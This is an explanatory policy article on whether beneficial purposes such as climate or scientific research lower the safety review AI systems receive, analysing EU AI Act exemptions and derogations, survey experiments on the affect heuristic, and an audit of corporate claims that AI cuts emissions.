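# Do beneficial purposes lower the safety scrutiny of AI?

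## What scrutiny is and how a stated purpose can change it

Before an AI system is used in a hospital, a market or an army, somebody may examine what could go wrong with it. How thorough that review is depends on the law, the institution that runs the system and how dangerous the system looks. It may also depend on how the system's makers describe it. Developers and governments often describe a system by the benefits they expect from it, such as new medicines, better flood forecasts or a safer country. Such a description is a *purpose framing*. The question is whether a system with a purpose framing gets weaker review than a comparable system without one. A purpose framing can sometimes increase scrutiny instead, since a medical claim can bring in regulators who would otherwise have no say over the product.

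### Scrutiny and hazard

Scrutiny means the risk review that a system actually gets, not the concern people express about it. It takes forms that leave evidence: a written risk assessment, tests with recorded results, review by people outside the developing organisation, conditions on release, and monitoring once people use the system. An outsider can ask whether each of these exists, who carried it out, and whether that person had the power to stop the project.

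The EU's AI Act gives an idea of what full scrutiny looks like. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) lists what the Act requires from the maker of a "high-risk" system. The maker must manage risks for as long as the system is in use, document design choices and steps against bias, and address accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including backup and fail-safe plans. It must also keep records throughout and in some cases register the system. All of these duties produce documentation, but a well-documented test can still be a poor one, so it matters who did the checking.

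How dangerous a system is, its hazard, is a separate matter. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A stated purpose gives some indication of the likelihood, because a program that six chemists run on one computer has fewer chances to hurt anyone than the same program on a million phones, but it doesn't show what the program could do if other people used it.

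A system's label is the least reliable guide to its hazards when the system is *dual-use*, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends with little or no change. A model that ranks molecules by toxicity helps a drug company discard poisonous candidates, but someone who wants a poison can use the same ranking to pick the most toxic ones. The label "drug safety" is accurate for this model, but it doesn't reduce the hazard.

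### The EU AI Act in outline

Several of the cases depend on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Lawmakers banned nine practices, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces among them. The next category is high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *Article 6* defines in two ways. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as software in robot-assisted surgery. It is normally also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes scoring exams, sorting CVs and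 rating people's credit. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the rest are largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as GPT and Gemini, which developers build into many different products.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider (the organisation that puts it out under its own name) must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for hiring, education and credit, carry out this assessment themselves. A notified body, an officially approved independent examiner, must assess biometric systems unless the provider has fully applied the official standards or specifications. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law. So a hiring tool subject to all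 the Act's high-risk requirements may still have no outside examination before release, and an exemption from the Act can remove less outside checking than the word "exemption" suggests.

The original eight bans have applied since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most other provisions since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the duties on high-risk systems through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament counted one published standard for high-risk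 systems by October 2026. The Omnibus also added the ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

Until December 2027, an exemption from the high-risk duties spares a developer only future obligations, since its competitors don't have to meet those duties yet either. A system on the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the duties unless its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An older system can therefore face fewer duties than a newer one, whatever its purpose.

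### Four routes from purpose to scrutiny

A stated purpose can change the scrutiny an AI system receives by excluding it from a law, changing its classification, qualifying it for a waiver, or influencing a reviewer's judgement. The examples of each are invented.

A *scope exclusion* exempts a whole class of systems from a law. Suppose a university group writes a program that ranks job applicants and uses it only in its own experiments on hiring bias. A recruitment company writes the same program and sells it. If the law excludes research tools, the company has to produce risk assessments, test results and logs, but the university does not. The AI Act has such exclusions for systems used only for scientific research and for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

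Lawmakers can instead cover every system and set the duties by *intended use*, meaning the use the maker declares. A wristband that records the pulse is a gadget if its maker sells it as a way to understand one's sleep. If the maker sells the same band, with the same algorithm, to detect a dangerous heart rhythm, it becomes a medical device and an outside body may have to examine it. Here the more beneficial purpose brings more review, so a firm that wants less has a reason to describe its product modestly.

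The AI Act relies heavily on classification. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* puts the provider's intended purpose second on its checklist, after whether the product is an AI system at all. Providers set out that purpose in their instructions, technical documents and sales material, so advertising copy counts as legal evidence of it. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day therefore advises that all these documents, including contracts, should be consistent. The firm was commenting on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Another firm, Arthur Cox, concludes from the same draft that a system whose intended purpose matches no use in Annex III cannot be high-risk under that annex.

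Providers have considerable but not complete control over how their systems are classified. According to Arthur Cox, putting a human in charge of the final decision does not lower a system's classification. A system with a listed use can be exempted if it poses no significant risk and, for example, does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but the provider must document its reasoning before release and register the system. A system that profiles people cannot be exempted.

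Drafters can also tie a rule to the hazard, and the Omnibus has two examples. Under its amended definition, a part of a product counts as a safety component if the maker intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever the maker intended. The new ban on intimate images covers systems that providers intend for making such images. It also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce them without adequate safeguards, even if the provider calls the product a photo editor.

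Under a *waiver*, or derogation, the law still covers the system, but an authority lets its operator skip or postpone a duty. For example, if heavy rain threatens a valley, a regulator might let a water company run new dam-control software for three months although its assessment is only half finished. The AI Act has such a provision, reprinted in RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*. A national authority may temporarily allow a high-risk system for exceptional reasons such as public security, human life and health or environmental protection, while the assessment continues. A waiver leaves more of a record than an exclusion because it involves a request, an official's approval and an end date, whereas a developer whose system is excluded typically files nothing.

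A reviewer's *judgement* can have the same effect without a special rule. People who weigh benefit against risk will accept a larger risk for a larger benefit, and they should. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee receives two applications to run the same software on the same 50,000 patient records, one to find pancreatic cancer earlier and one to plan bed numbers, and approves only the cancer project. If the members found the same privacy risk in both and thought it worth taking only for cancer, the purpose changed their decision but not their scrutiny. If they asked only the bed planners how they would stop anyone from re-identifying patients, the purpose changed the scrutiny. The letters to the applicants would be the same in both cases, and only the committee's minutes, which outsiders seldom see, would show the difference.

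### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who complains that good causes get less scrutiny may mean that the legal duties are lighter, that reviewers do less, or that the public worries less. Each claim needs different evidence. Legal duties are set out in statutes and policies. Reviewers' files show the tests they demanded, the questions they asked, and the conditions they set. Public worry can be measured with surveys.

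Legal requirements, the checks reviewers carry out, and public concern can differ. A research tool may be exempt from a law and still spend a year under review by a university board. An overworked official may approve one system with little scrutiny but not another that is subject to the same rules. A survey experiment can show that a climate label makes people more relaxed about an AI system without showing that any regulator dropped a test because of it. Public feeling may well influence lawmakers and reviewers in time, but that claim needs its own support.

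### Label or something else

If a science tool gets less review than a commercial one, the "science" label may not be the reason. Science tools are often small, academic, less dangerous or early in development, and any of those could explain the lighter review. Wernick and Meding argue that researchers lack the time, budget and expertise to meet the AI Act's obligations. A lawmaker could ease those obligations for that reason alone.

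A science label can appear to reduce scrutiny even when testers ignore it. Suppose that of 100 science tools, 80 are prototypes and 20 are in wide use, while 100 commercial tools have the opposite split. Outside experts test 10% of prototypes and 70% of widely used tools, regardless of label. They therefore test 8 prototypes and 14 widely used tools in the science group, or 22%, and 2 prototypes and 56 widely used tools in the commercial group, or 58%. The gap of 36 percentage points comes entirely from the different shares of prototypes in the two groups.

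To measure how a stated purpose affects scrutiny, an analyst can compare systems of similar size, capability and stage, from similar makers. But matching on stage can hide the effect if the label changes what stage a system appears to be at. If a company calls a product with a million users a "research preview", and reviewers therefore treat it as early-stage work, an analyst who compares it only with other early-stage systems will miss the label's effect. It is safer to match systems on facts that the label cannot change, such as the number of users or what the model can do in tests.

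This problem mostly disappears for written law. Where a statute exempts systems used for research, one can hold the system fixed, change its declared use and see how the legal duties change. This comparison doesn't show whether research systems really do tend to be safer, which would give lawmakers a good reason for the exemption. The effect of a stated purpose on reviewers' behaviour is much harder to determine, since almost nobody submits the same system twice under two descriptions.

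### Four questions for every case

Four questions make the cases comparable. The first is what the label is and who applied it. A purpose written into a statute has a different force from one in a press release, and a purpose that binds the user by contract differs from both.

The next step is to compare this with the review a similar system would get without the label. The baseline should be the review such systems actually receive, which may be a self-assessment or a duty that does not start until 2027. Using an ideal inspection that no one carries out as the baseline would make every exemption look worse than it is.

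The third question concerns *substitute review*, meaning other oversight that may cover an exempt system, such as an ethics committee, a funder's conditions or a military test office. EU lawmakers built a version of this question into the Omnibus, which lets the Commission switch off some of the AI Act's requirements for a product only if that product's own safety law protects people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. When they exempted machinery from most of the Act, they also told the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Many purpose-based exemptions have no such condition. For those, one has to look for substitute review and judge it by the same evidence as any other scrutiny, namely documents, tests, the involvement of outsiders, conditions and monitoring.

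The last question is what happened. The outcome may be an injury, a data breach, a refusal, a useful drug, or nothing anyone recorded. An absence of records is the hardest to interpret, because light scrutiny usually includes light monitoring. If nobody was monitoring a system, the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that it did none.

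## Climate: a survey experiment, EU derogations and company claims

Reviewers almost never see the same AI system under two descriptions, but survey experiments can approximate that comparison. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 people in the United States into groups, gave each group a different account of AI and compared their answers. Some read that AI would help the climate, and others read that AI would harm it. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick a hypothesis after seeing the data.

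### How climate messages changed public opinion

The experiment had four message groups and a control group that read nothing. Two groups read a positive text, which said that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050. Combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon electricity, it could cut energy use by 40% and carbon emissions by up to 90%. One version credited a scientific study and the other a news article. The other two groups read a negative text, also in science and news versions. It said that adding AI to every Google search would take 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland uses, and that AI's worldwide demand could rival that of the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden.

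Everyone then answered questions on scales from -100 to 100. The table shows the difference between each set of readers and the control group, with the science and news versions combined. The p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least that large if the text had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Opinion | After the positive text | After the negative text |
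|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 (p < 0.0001) | -29.4 (p < 0.0001) |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 (p < 0.0001) | -6.3 (p = 0.017) |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | -4.2 (p = 0.069) | +5.4 (p = 0.027) |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (p = 0.570) | -10.5 (p = 0.001) |

The positive text had a large effect on beliefs about the environment and on support for subsidies, but not on support for regulation. Brodeur and colleagues report in their abstract that positive messages led to "lower support for regulation", but they acknowledge in the paper that the combined result is not significant.

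Their test was also lenient. Except for the question about humanity, the p-values in the table are one-sided, so they count only differences in the predicted direction and are half the size of the more common two-sided values. This choice is legitimate because the team had registered a directional prediction. But on a two-sided test, the p-values for regulation would be about 0.14 for the positive text and 0.054 for the negative one, and neither would be significant.

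Taken alone, the news version of the positive text did lower support for regulation, by 6.0 points (one-sided p = 0.034). This is weak evidence that praise from journalists has an effect that praise from scientists lacks. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the outcomes the researchers measured, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

Even if the 4.2-point drop is real, it is small. The control group averaged 41.7 on the regulation question, so people who had just read about AI's climate benefits still averaged about 37, well on the side of stricter rules. Support for subsidies changed much more, perhaps because the positive text and the subsidy question were both about energy in buildings, while the regulation question was about AI companies in general. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the same overlap may explain why the negative text, which was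 about AI more broadly, affected support for subsidies less than the positive text did. A climate message may increase support for the product it describes more easily than it reduces support for rules on a whole industry. The positive text also did not make people more hopeful about AI's effect on humanity, their work or their own lives.

The experiment's regulation question was about environmental rules, and no participant reviewed an AI system for safety. A drop in support would not have to be a mistake, because someone who has just learned that an industry will reduce emissions has some reason to want fewer environmental rules for it. It would be more worrying if news of a benefit made people see less danger in something unrelated, such as if a flood-forecasting program's usefulness made its security flaws seem less serious. Psychologists studied effects like this long before the current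 wave of AI.

### The affect heuristic

People who judge a technology to be high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) linked this pattern to a person's overall opinion of the technology. People who like something tend to see it as both useful and safe. Actual risk and benefit may well rise together. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) notes that societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless, so most of the dangerous ones that remain have some benefit.

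Finucane and colleagues explain the pattern by an *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people rely on a feeling that something is good or bad. When a survey asks about the risks of nuclear power, people answer from their general feeling about it instead of working through what could go wrong. They use the same feeling to judge its benefits. If this is right, even a text that covers only benefits should lower how risky people judge a technology to be.

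The team tested the idea on just over 200 students at the University of Oregon. Each student rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Depending on which of four groups the student was in, the texts described only high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described independence from oil imports and support for economic growth. The instructions mentioned that the technologies also had risks but did not discuss them. After reading the high-benefit texts, students rated all three technologies as less risky, on average, than they had before.

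Many students did not react this way. The reading shifted the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of 657 cases across all four kinds of text. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. Some of these changes are probably noise, and no group rated the technologies twice without reading anything, which would have measured it. So the gap between 45% and 23% is a better guide to the effect than the 45% alone. Finucane and colleagues concede that they have not ruled out ordinary reasoning as an explanation. For example, a student might infer that a country would not rely on such a useful power source unless somebody had made it reasonably safe.

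Research on AI has found a similar pattern. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses, from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The more people called a use risky, the fewer tended to call it beneficial (a correlation of -0.43, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Five qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, while risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%.

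Perceived benefit strongly predicted the acceptability of personal uses. For uses by organisations, such as employers, schools and public bodies, benefit was not a significant predictor once the analysis included the other four qualities, but reduced accountability was. People may be less willing to let benefits excuse an AI use when an organisation is responsible for it, and high-risk rules are mostly about organisations. However, the analysis covered only 40 organisational uses, so it could have missed a moderate effect of benefit.

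A benefit may also reassure people least when they already see a serious risk. Rahman, Babiker and colleagues, in *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 in the Arab Gulf states about cleaning robots and smart cars. Those who expected more positive change from a system had fewer ethical concerns about it, mainly in scenarios where an error could do serious harm. The researchers conclude that expected benefits weaken the link between perceived risk and ethical concern, but their coefficients show the opposite. The interaction between risk and positive change is positive in all four high-stakes analyses, so risk and concern were more closely linked among people who expected more benefit.

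Both surveys are correlational, so a general liking for a system could explain all the answers. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports experiments that varied how AI was described. In one, 862 people in Germany read an article about a chatbot that answered patients better than doctors did. The article emphasised either progress or risk, and readers of the progress version trusted the AI more. In another, 868 people read about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot. The framing affected their opinion of the chatbot only indirectly, through lower fear. Neither experiment included a neutral article, so the risk version may have lowered trust, rather than the progress version raising it.

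These researchers tested students and members of the public, not professional reviewers. The subjects had little time and nothing to lose by a wrong answer. A safety assessor has a checklist and a file of test results, which should leave less room for a general feeling to affect the judgment. But assessors do work under time pressure, and Finucane and colleagues found some evidence that time pressure matters. When they gave students about five seconds per rating, the average correlation between risk and benefit went from -0.33 to -0.45, a difference of borderline significance. A direct test would give two groups of assessors the same technical file, with a climate purpose on the cover for one group and a commercial purpose for the other, and count the tests and conditions each group demanded.

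### Environmental purposes in the AI Act

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, can change a developer's duties when a system has an environmental purpose, regardless of how reviewers feel about that purpose. Article 46 lets a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as environmental protection. Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data.

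A provider that wants the waiver must send a justified request to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, and must finish the assessment without undue delay. The waiver postpones the assessment, but the authority can grant it only after concluding that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The authority must then inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

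Whether this amounts to less scrutiny depends on the system. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so a company that sells safety software for an electricity grid can normally release it without outside examination. If the company requests a waiver, it can release the software sooner, but an official has to judge it first. The waiver could therefore bring more outside scrutiny than the normal procedure, if the official checks the company's claims. For a biometric system that a notified body must assess, the waiver postpones that independent assessment.

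An environmental reason also carries less weight than a threat to life. In urgent cases, civil protection and law-enforcement authorities may use a system first and request permission afterwards, but only for reasons of public security or when there is an imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. An oil spill that endangers only seabirds would not qualify.

Much climate AI does not need an Article 46 waiver. A program that forecasts wind or finds deforestation in satellite images does not normally match any use in Annex III, so it has no conformity assessment to postpone. The high-risk duties for listed systems do not start until December 2027, so providers have little reason to request a waiver before then. It is not yet clear how strictly authorities will interpret "environmental protection".

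EU law generally forbids organisations from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. Article 59 relaxes this rule inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which a regulator supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of several areas, which include climate change, pollution, biodiversity and sustainable energy, but also public health, transport safety and the quality of public services.

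Suppose an electricity company holds household meter readings collected for billing. Under Article 59, it could apply to use them to train a program that balances solar power on the grid. A retailer could not apply to use the same readings to work out when people are at home and advertise to them then.

The electricity company would still have to show that it needs the readings to satisfy the Act's high-risk requirements and that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. It would have to keep the readings in an isolated environment, monitor the risks to the households, keep logs, and delete the readings at the end. The processing could not lead to decisions that affect those households. As written, these conditions amount to a demanding substitute review, and a company outside the sandbox might face less scrutiny.

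The duty to delete covers the data but not the trained model, which can leave the sandbox and be sold. The company might later adapt its grid program to a use unrelated to the climate. This would be *function creep*, the spread of a system beyond its approved purpose. Other laws would still apply to the new use, but the sandbox regulator's approval would not have covered it. Authorities must normally publish a short summary of each project that relies on Article 59, so outsiders should at least be able to compare the projects that entered as climate projects with what was later sold.

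### Company claims that AI cuts emissions

Companies can describe their AI as good for the climate without anyone's approval. Ketan Joshi (2026) examined the evidence behind such descriptions in *The AI Climate Hoax*. He is an analyst who has worked for renewable energy companies, and he produced the report with campaign groups. He collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. The claims came from eight prominent sources: two chapters of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), a research article by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, four publications by Microsoft or its staff, and Google's 2025 environmental report.

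Joshi recorded the strongest evidence cited for each claim. He found a published academic paper for 26% of the claims, a corporate publication for 29%, and other material, such as news reports or unpublished papers, for 8%. He found no cited evidence for 36%.

The campaign group Stand.earth, in *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), announced these results under the headline that 74% of the claims were "unproven". That figure matches the share that did not cite a published academic paper, which is a weaker finding. A claim without a citation can be true, and Joshi did not test whether the claims were true or check the mathematical models behind the largest ones. He acknowledges that many of the examples cite published research and that some involve measured reductions. Still, anyone who accepts a risk for the sake of a benefit needs to know that the benefit exists, and for over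 a third of these claims the companies and institutions offered nothing that could be checked.

Some claims look much weaker once someone checks their references. Google's representatives said that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits. Joshi traced this figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, whose staff had extrapolated it from their experience with clients. In the IEA report, he found a claim that AI had cut a cruise company's fuel use by 5%, sourced to a maritime website that names no human authors.

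Other claims credit AI with emissions cuts that also have other causes. Google reported that its Solar API, which maps how much power rooftops could produce, would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. According to Joshi's reading of the footnotes, the 6 million tonnes are the total savings from the solar panels, including any panels that people would have installed without the tool. The positive text in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness because its most impressive figures, the 40% and 90% cuts, depended on government policies and low-carbon electricity as well as AI.

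Joshi's main objection is that most of the claims concern a different kind of AI from the one driving the growth in energy use. He classified 150 of the 154 claims (97%) as being about "traditional" AI, such as forecasting programs and image recognition. Only four, all from a 2023 Microsoft publication, involved general chatbots like ChatGPT. His traditional category is broad and includes narrow generative tools, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports. In energy scenarios that he cites from the company Schneider Electric, generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. A company could build a wind forecaster without building a general chatbot, so the forecaster's benefits do not justify the chatbot's emissions. By the same reasoning, they do not justify lighter safety testing of the chatbot.

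Brodeur and colleagues found mixed evidence that the public confuses AI in buildings with AI chatbots. People who read their positive text about AI in buildings were more willing to buy a chatbot subscription, by 8.0 points (two-sided p = 0.021), but did not expect to use chatbots any more than the control group did.

Outsiders also lack the figures needed to weigh the benefits against the harms. Joshi reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft do not disclose how much of their growing energy demand comes from AI. *NVIDIA'S AI Climate hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a follow-up investigation by eight campaign groups, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia claims a "consensus" that AI will be a net benefit for the climate but does not disclose the emissions from the use of its products. Nvidia did not answer the groups' request for comment before their deadline.

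Climate claims might affect official reviews most directly when a company applies to build a data centre. These reviews differ from safety testing because planning and environmental officials look at a site's power, water and emissions, not at what the AI models inside it could do. Companies do direct climate claims at policymakers. Google, for example, repeated the 5 to 10% figure in a policy roadmap for the European Union in April 2025. But Joshi's audit covers only what companies and institutions wrote, not how officials responded. Showing an effect on permits would require finding decisions in which officials accepted AI's climate benefits as a reason to approve a site or shorten its review.

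Joshi does describe cases in which data centres weakened climate policy. Some US utilities have kept coal plants open longer, and Australia's Climate Change Authority recommended a weaker emissions target for 2035, partly because of data centres. In both cases the reason given was the electricity that data centres will need, not the good AI might do for the climate.

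## Scientific research: the exemption in the EU AI Act

A scientific purpose, unlike an environmental one, can take a system out of the AI Act altogether. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", or to their output. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that lawmakers kept this wording in the July 2026 amendments. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development on any AI system until somebody places it on the market or puts it into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

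*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption. Both rely on two legal terms. *Placing on the market* means offering a system to others in the EU for the first time, for money or for free. *Putting into service* means using a system for its intended purpose for the first time, including a system an organisation built for itself.

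The development-phase exemption depends on a system's stage, not its purpose, so it does not favour science. A company building a commercial hiring tool benefits as much as a university building a program to sort galaxies. The scientific-use exemption does depend on purpose, because it continues once the system is in use, when a similar commercial system would have to comply.

Some duties remain in either case. Recital 25, reprinted in the AI Act Explorer, says that all research and development should follow recognised ethical and professional standards and other EU law, such as data protection law. A system that results from product research must comply with the Act if somebody sells it or puts it to use. So must any general tool that researchers use in their work. The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* warns staff that the scientific-use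 exemption does not apply to tools already on the market.

A recital is an introductory passage that helps readers interpret an EU law but is not legally binding. Article 2(8) repeats the duty to obey other EU law, but the ethical standards appear only in the recital. Any ethics review of an exempt project therefore has to come from national law, a funder or the institution itself.

### One hospital model from training to care

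Suppose a university hospital trains a model to find lung cancer on chest scans. The researchers want to publish their work, and the hospital hopes to use the model on patients one day. The finished product would probably count as high-risk under the Act because it is medical software.

While the team trains the model on old scans, the development-phase exemption in Article 2(8) applies. It covers commercial development too, so the hospital's plans for the model don't affect it. Those plans probably rule out the scientific-use exemption, because research is not the model's sole purpose. Data protection law still applies to the patients' scans.

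Next, the team connects the model to the hospital's scanners for six months. The model analyses each new scan and sends its prediction to the researchers but not to the doctors. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers this *silent mode*. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, but it does not define "real-world conditions".

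Meszaros and colleagues reason that silently testing a diagnostic model, with no doctor seeing the results, may still count as testing it for its intended purpose. The Act would then require prior approval, informed consent, oversight and a time limit. Checking only the hardware, the data connection or the model's tolerance of noise might still belong to the development phase. In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) read the exemption more narrowly and argue that a system loses it once somebody uses the system in a real environment with real data. Taken literally, that could rule out the exemption even for a check of the data connection.

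One argument for leniency is that if the team waited a month and took the same scans from the archive, the work would look like ordinary laboratory testing, yet the patients' treatment would be the same. The strict reading makes more sense for another example from Meszaros and colleagues, a device that records conversations between patients and doctors and streams them to a laboratory. In that case, the test itself collects private information that nobody would otherwise have recorded.

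Purpose matters most at this step, because Article 2(6) has no clause about real-world testing. Suppose a second hospital built the same model only to study how tumours grow, with no intention of using it in care. On the plain wording, it could run the same six-month test outside the Act, while the first hospital might need approval and consent. Patients would face the same risks in both hospitals. How much protection the second hospital's patients would lose depends on what data protection law and the local ethics committee already require.

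After the test, the first team publishes a paper and uploads the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that anyone can download and run the model. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue that publication can end both exemptions, in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. The scientific-use exemption mentions only putting a system into service, not placing it on the market, and a free download may count as placing it on the market.

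The main counterargument is that the Act's definition requires a "commercial activity". The European Commission's guide to product rules, known as the Blue Guide, does not count occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists, and a university that uploads one model is more like them than like a software company. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety, and that it expressly applies to public bodies. If "commercial" excluded all public bodies, the Act would not cover many of the uses it was written for. The Blue Guide calls for a case-by-case judgement, so the outcome is uncertain.

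Their argument is weaker for this hospital than for some other researchers. The high-risk duties apply to AI *systems*, and a file of weights is arguably only a *model*. Wernick and Meding accept that this distinction might let the team avoid the duties, but they consider it uncertain. If the team adds a web page where visitors can upload a scan and get a prediction, it probably has a system. An open-source licence would not remove the duties, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems. Wernick and Meding think that labelling the model "for research only" would not remove them either where the risks are obvious.

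Safety is a good reason for duties to begin at publication, because the team cannot recall the copies or control who uses them. But that danger depends little on whether the upload was commercial. A doctor who relies on a bad model can miss a cancer just as easily whether the model was free or paid.

Finally, the hospital's radiologists start using the model to decide which patients need a biopsy. Both exemptions have now clearly ended. Meszaros and colleagues use almost the same case as an example of a system that is not exempt. In their example, a hospital research unit moves its own lung cancer system into routine care.

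It is less clear how far back the duties reach. The high-risk rules require records of design choices and training data, but the team made those choices while it was exempt. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether someone must check a trained model back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. Wernick and Meding advise developers to plan for compliance during the research phase. A team that expects its model to reach patients can therefore use the exemption to postpone much of the paperwork, but not to avoid it.

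Whether the exemption applies can depend on why a system was developed, even if nobody ever uses it in patient care. Meszaros and colleagues describe a university that buys a commercial lung cancer detector and uses it only for research. The exemption does not apply, because the company developed the detector for another purpose. They find the law unclear when a team starts building a melanoma detector for patients but later decides to finish it purely for research. The "sole purpose" test seems too strict in both cases, since neither system affects anyone's treatment.

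### Too easy to abuse or too narrow to use

Some critics fear *regulatory arbitrage*, in which firms use gaps in a law to avoid its stricter requirements. Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, raised this concern about the draft Act in 2023. According to Aalborg University's seminar announcement, *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she argued that the draft ignored how modern research combines several disciplines and mixes public and private organisations. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the term *avoision* for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking the law, and predicts that firms will try this in three areas, one of which is the Act's scope.

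Meszaros and colleagues imagine how a developer might exploit the research exemption. A company could split a diagnostic platform into three systems and declare real-world testing only for the one that prepares images. The two diagnostic models would officially stay in the laboratory but still benefit from the live data. Another developer could claim to be running a simulation while feeding it data from real patients. A Belgian company could hire an Indian one to test its model on patients in India.

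The researchers stress that these cases are hypothetical and that such schemes would probably break the law if they affected people in the EU. This is least reassuring for the Indian trial, because the people at risk are in India. The study is a legal analysis without data on what developers do, so it shows that gaps exist but not that anyone has used them.

They also worry that companies will develop products as "science" and commercialise them later. A company that did this could avoid some early costs and perhaps the conditions on real-world tests, but the exemption would end when the product reached customers.

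Wernick and Meding make the opposite complaint, arguing that the scientific-use exemption covers little more than systems a team uses in-house or gives directly to a research partner. Major AI conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, so researchers who follow their field's norms could face duties designed for companies. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million. Even studying a banned system could be risky if another organisation made it.

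They put the probability that the Act will influence research above 50%, based on experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This is a modest prediction, since even a small delay to a few projects would count as influence. They concede that regulators are unlikely to prioritise research organisations. Their more plausible worry is that cautious university lawyers will block publications that the Act would have allowed.

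The two camps propose different remedies. Meszaros and colleagues want clearer definitions of "scientific research" and "real-world conditions", a process for deciding when a system has left the research stage, and clarification about silent mode. They also suggest transparency requirements for research projects with private partners. Wernick and Meding want lawmakers or the Commission to specify when academic publication triggers the Act and whether a research-only licence protects people who publish a model. They would also give researchers covered by the Act the same concessions as small companies.

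Most of these proposals are compatible, and Wernick and Meding agree with Colonna that commercial developers should not be able to use the exemptions to escape their duties. The proposals are hardest to reconcile on the question of publication. If universities could publish freely, a company could have a university partner release a model that the company would otherwise have to bring into compliance. A transparency requirement would reveal the partnership but would not require anyone to test the model.

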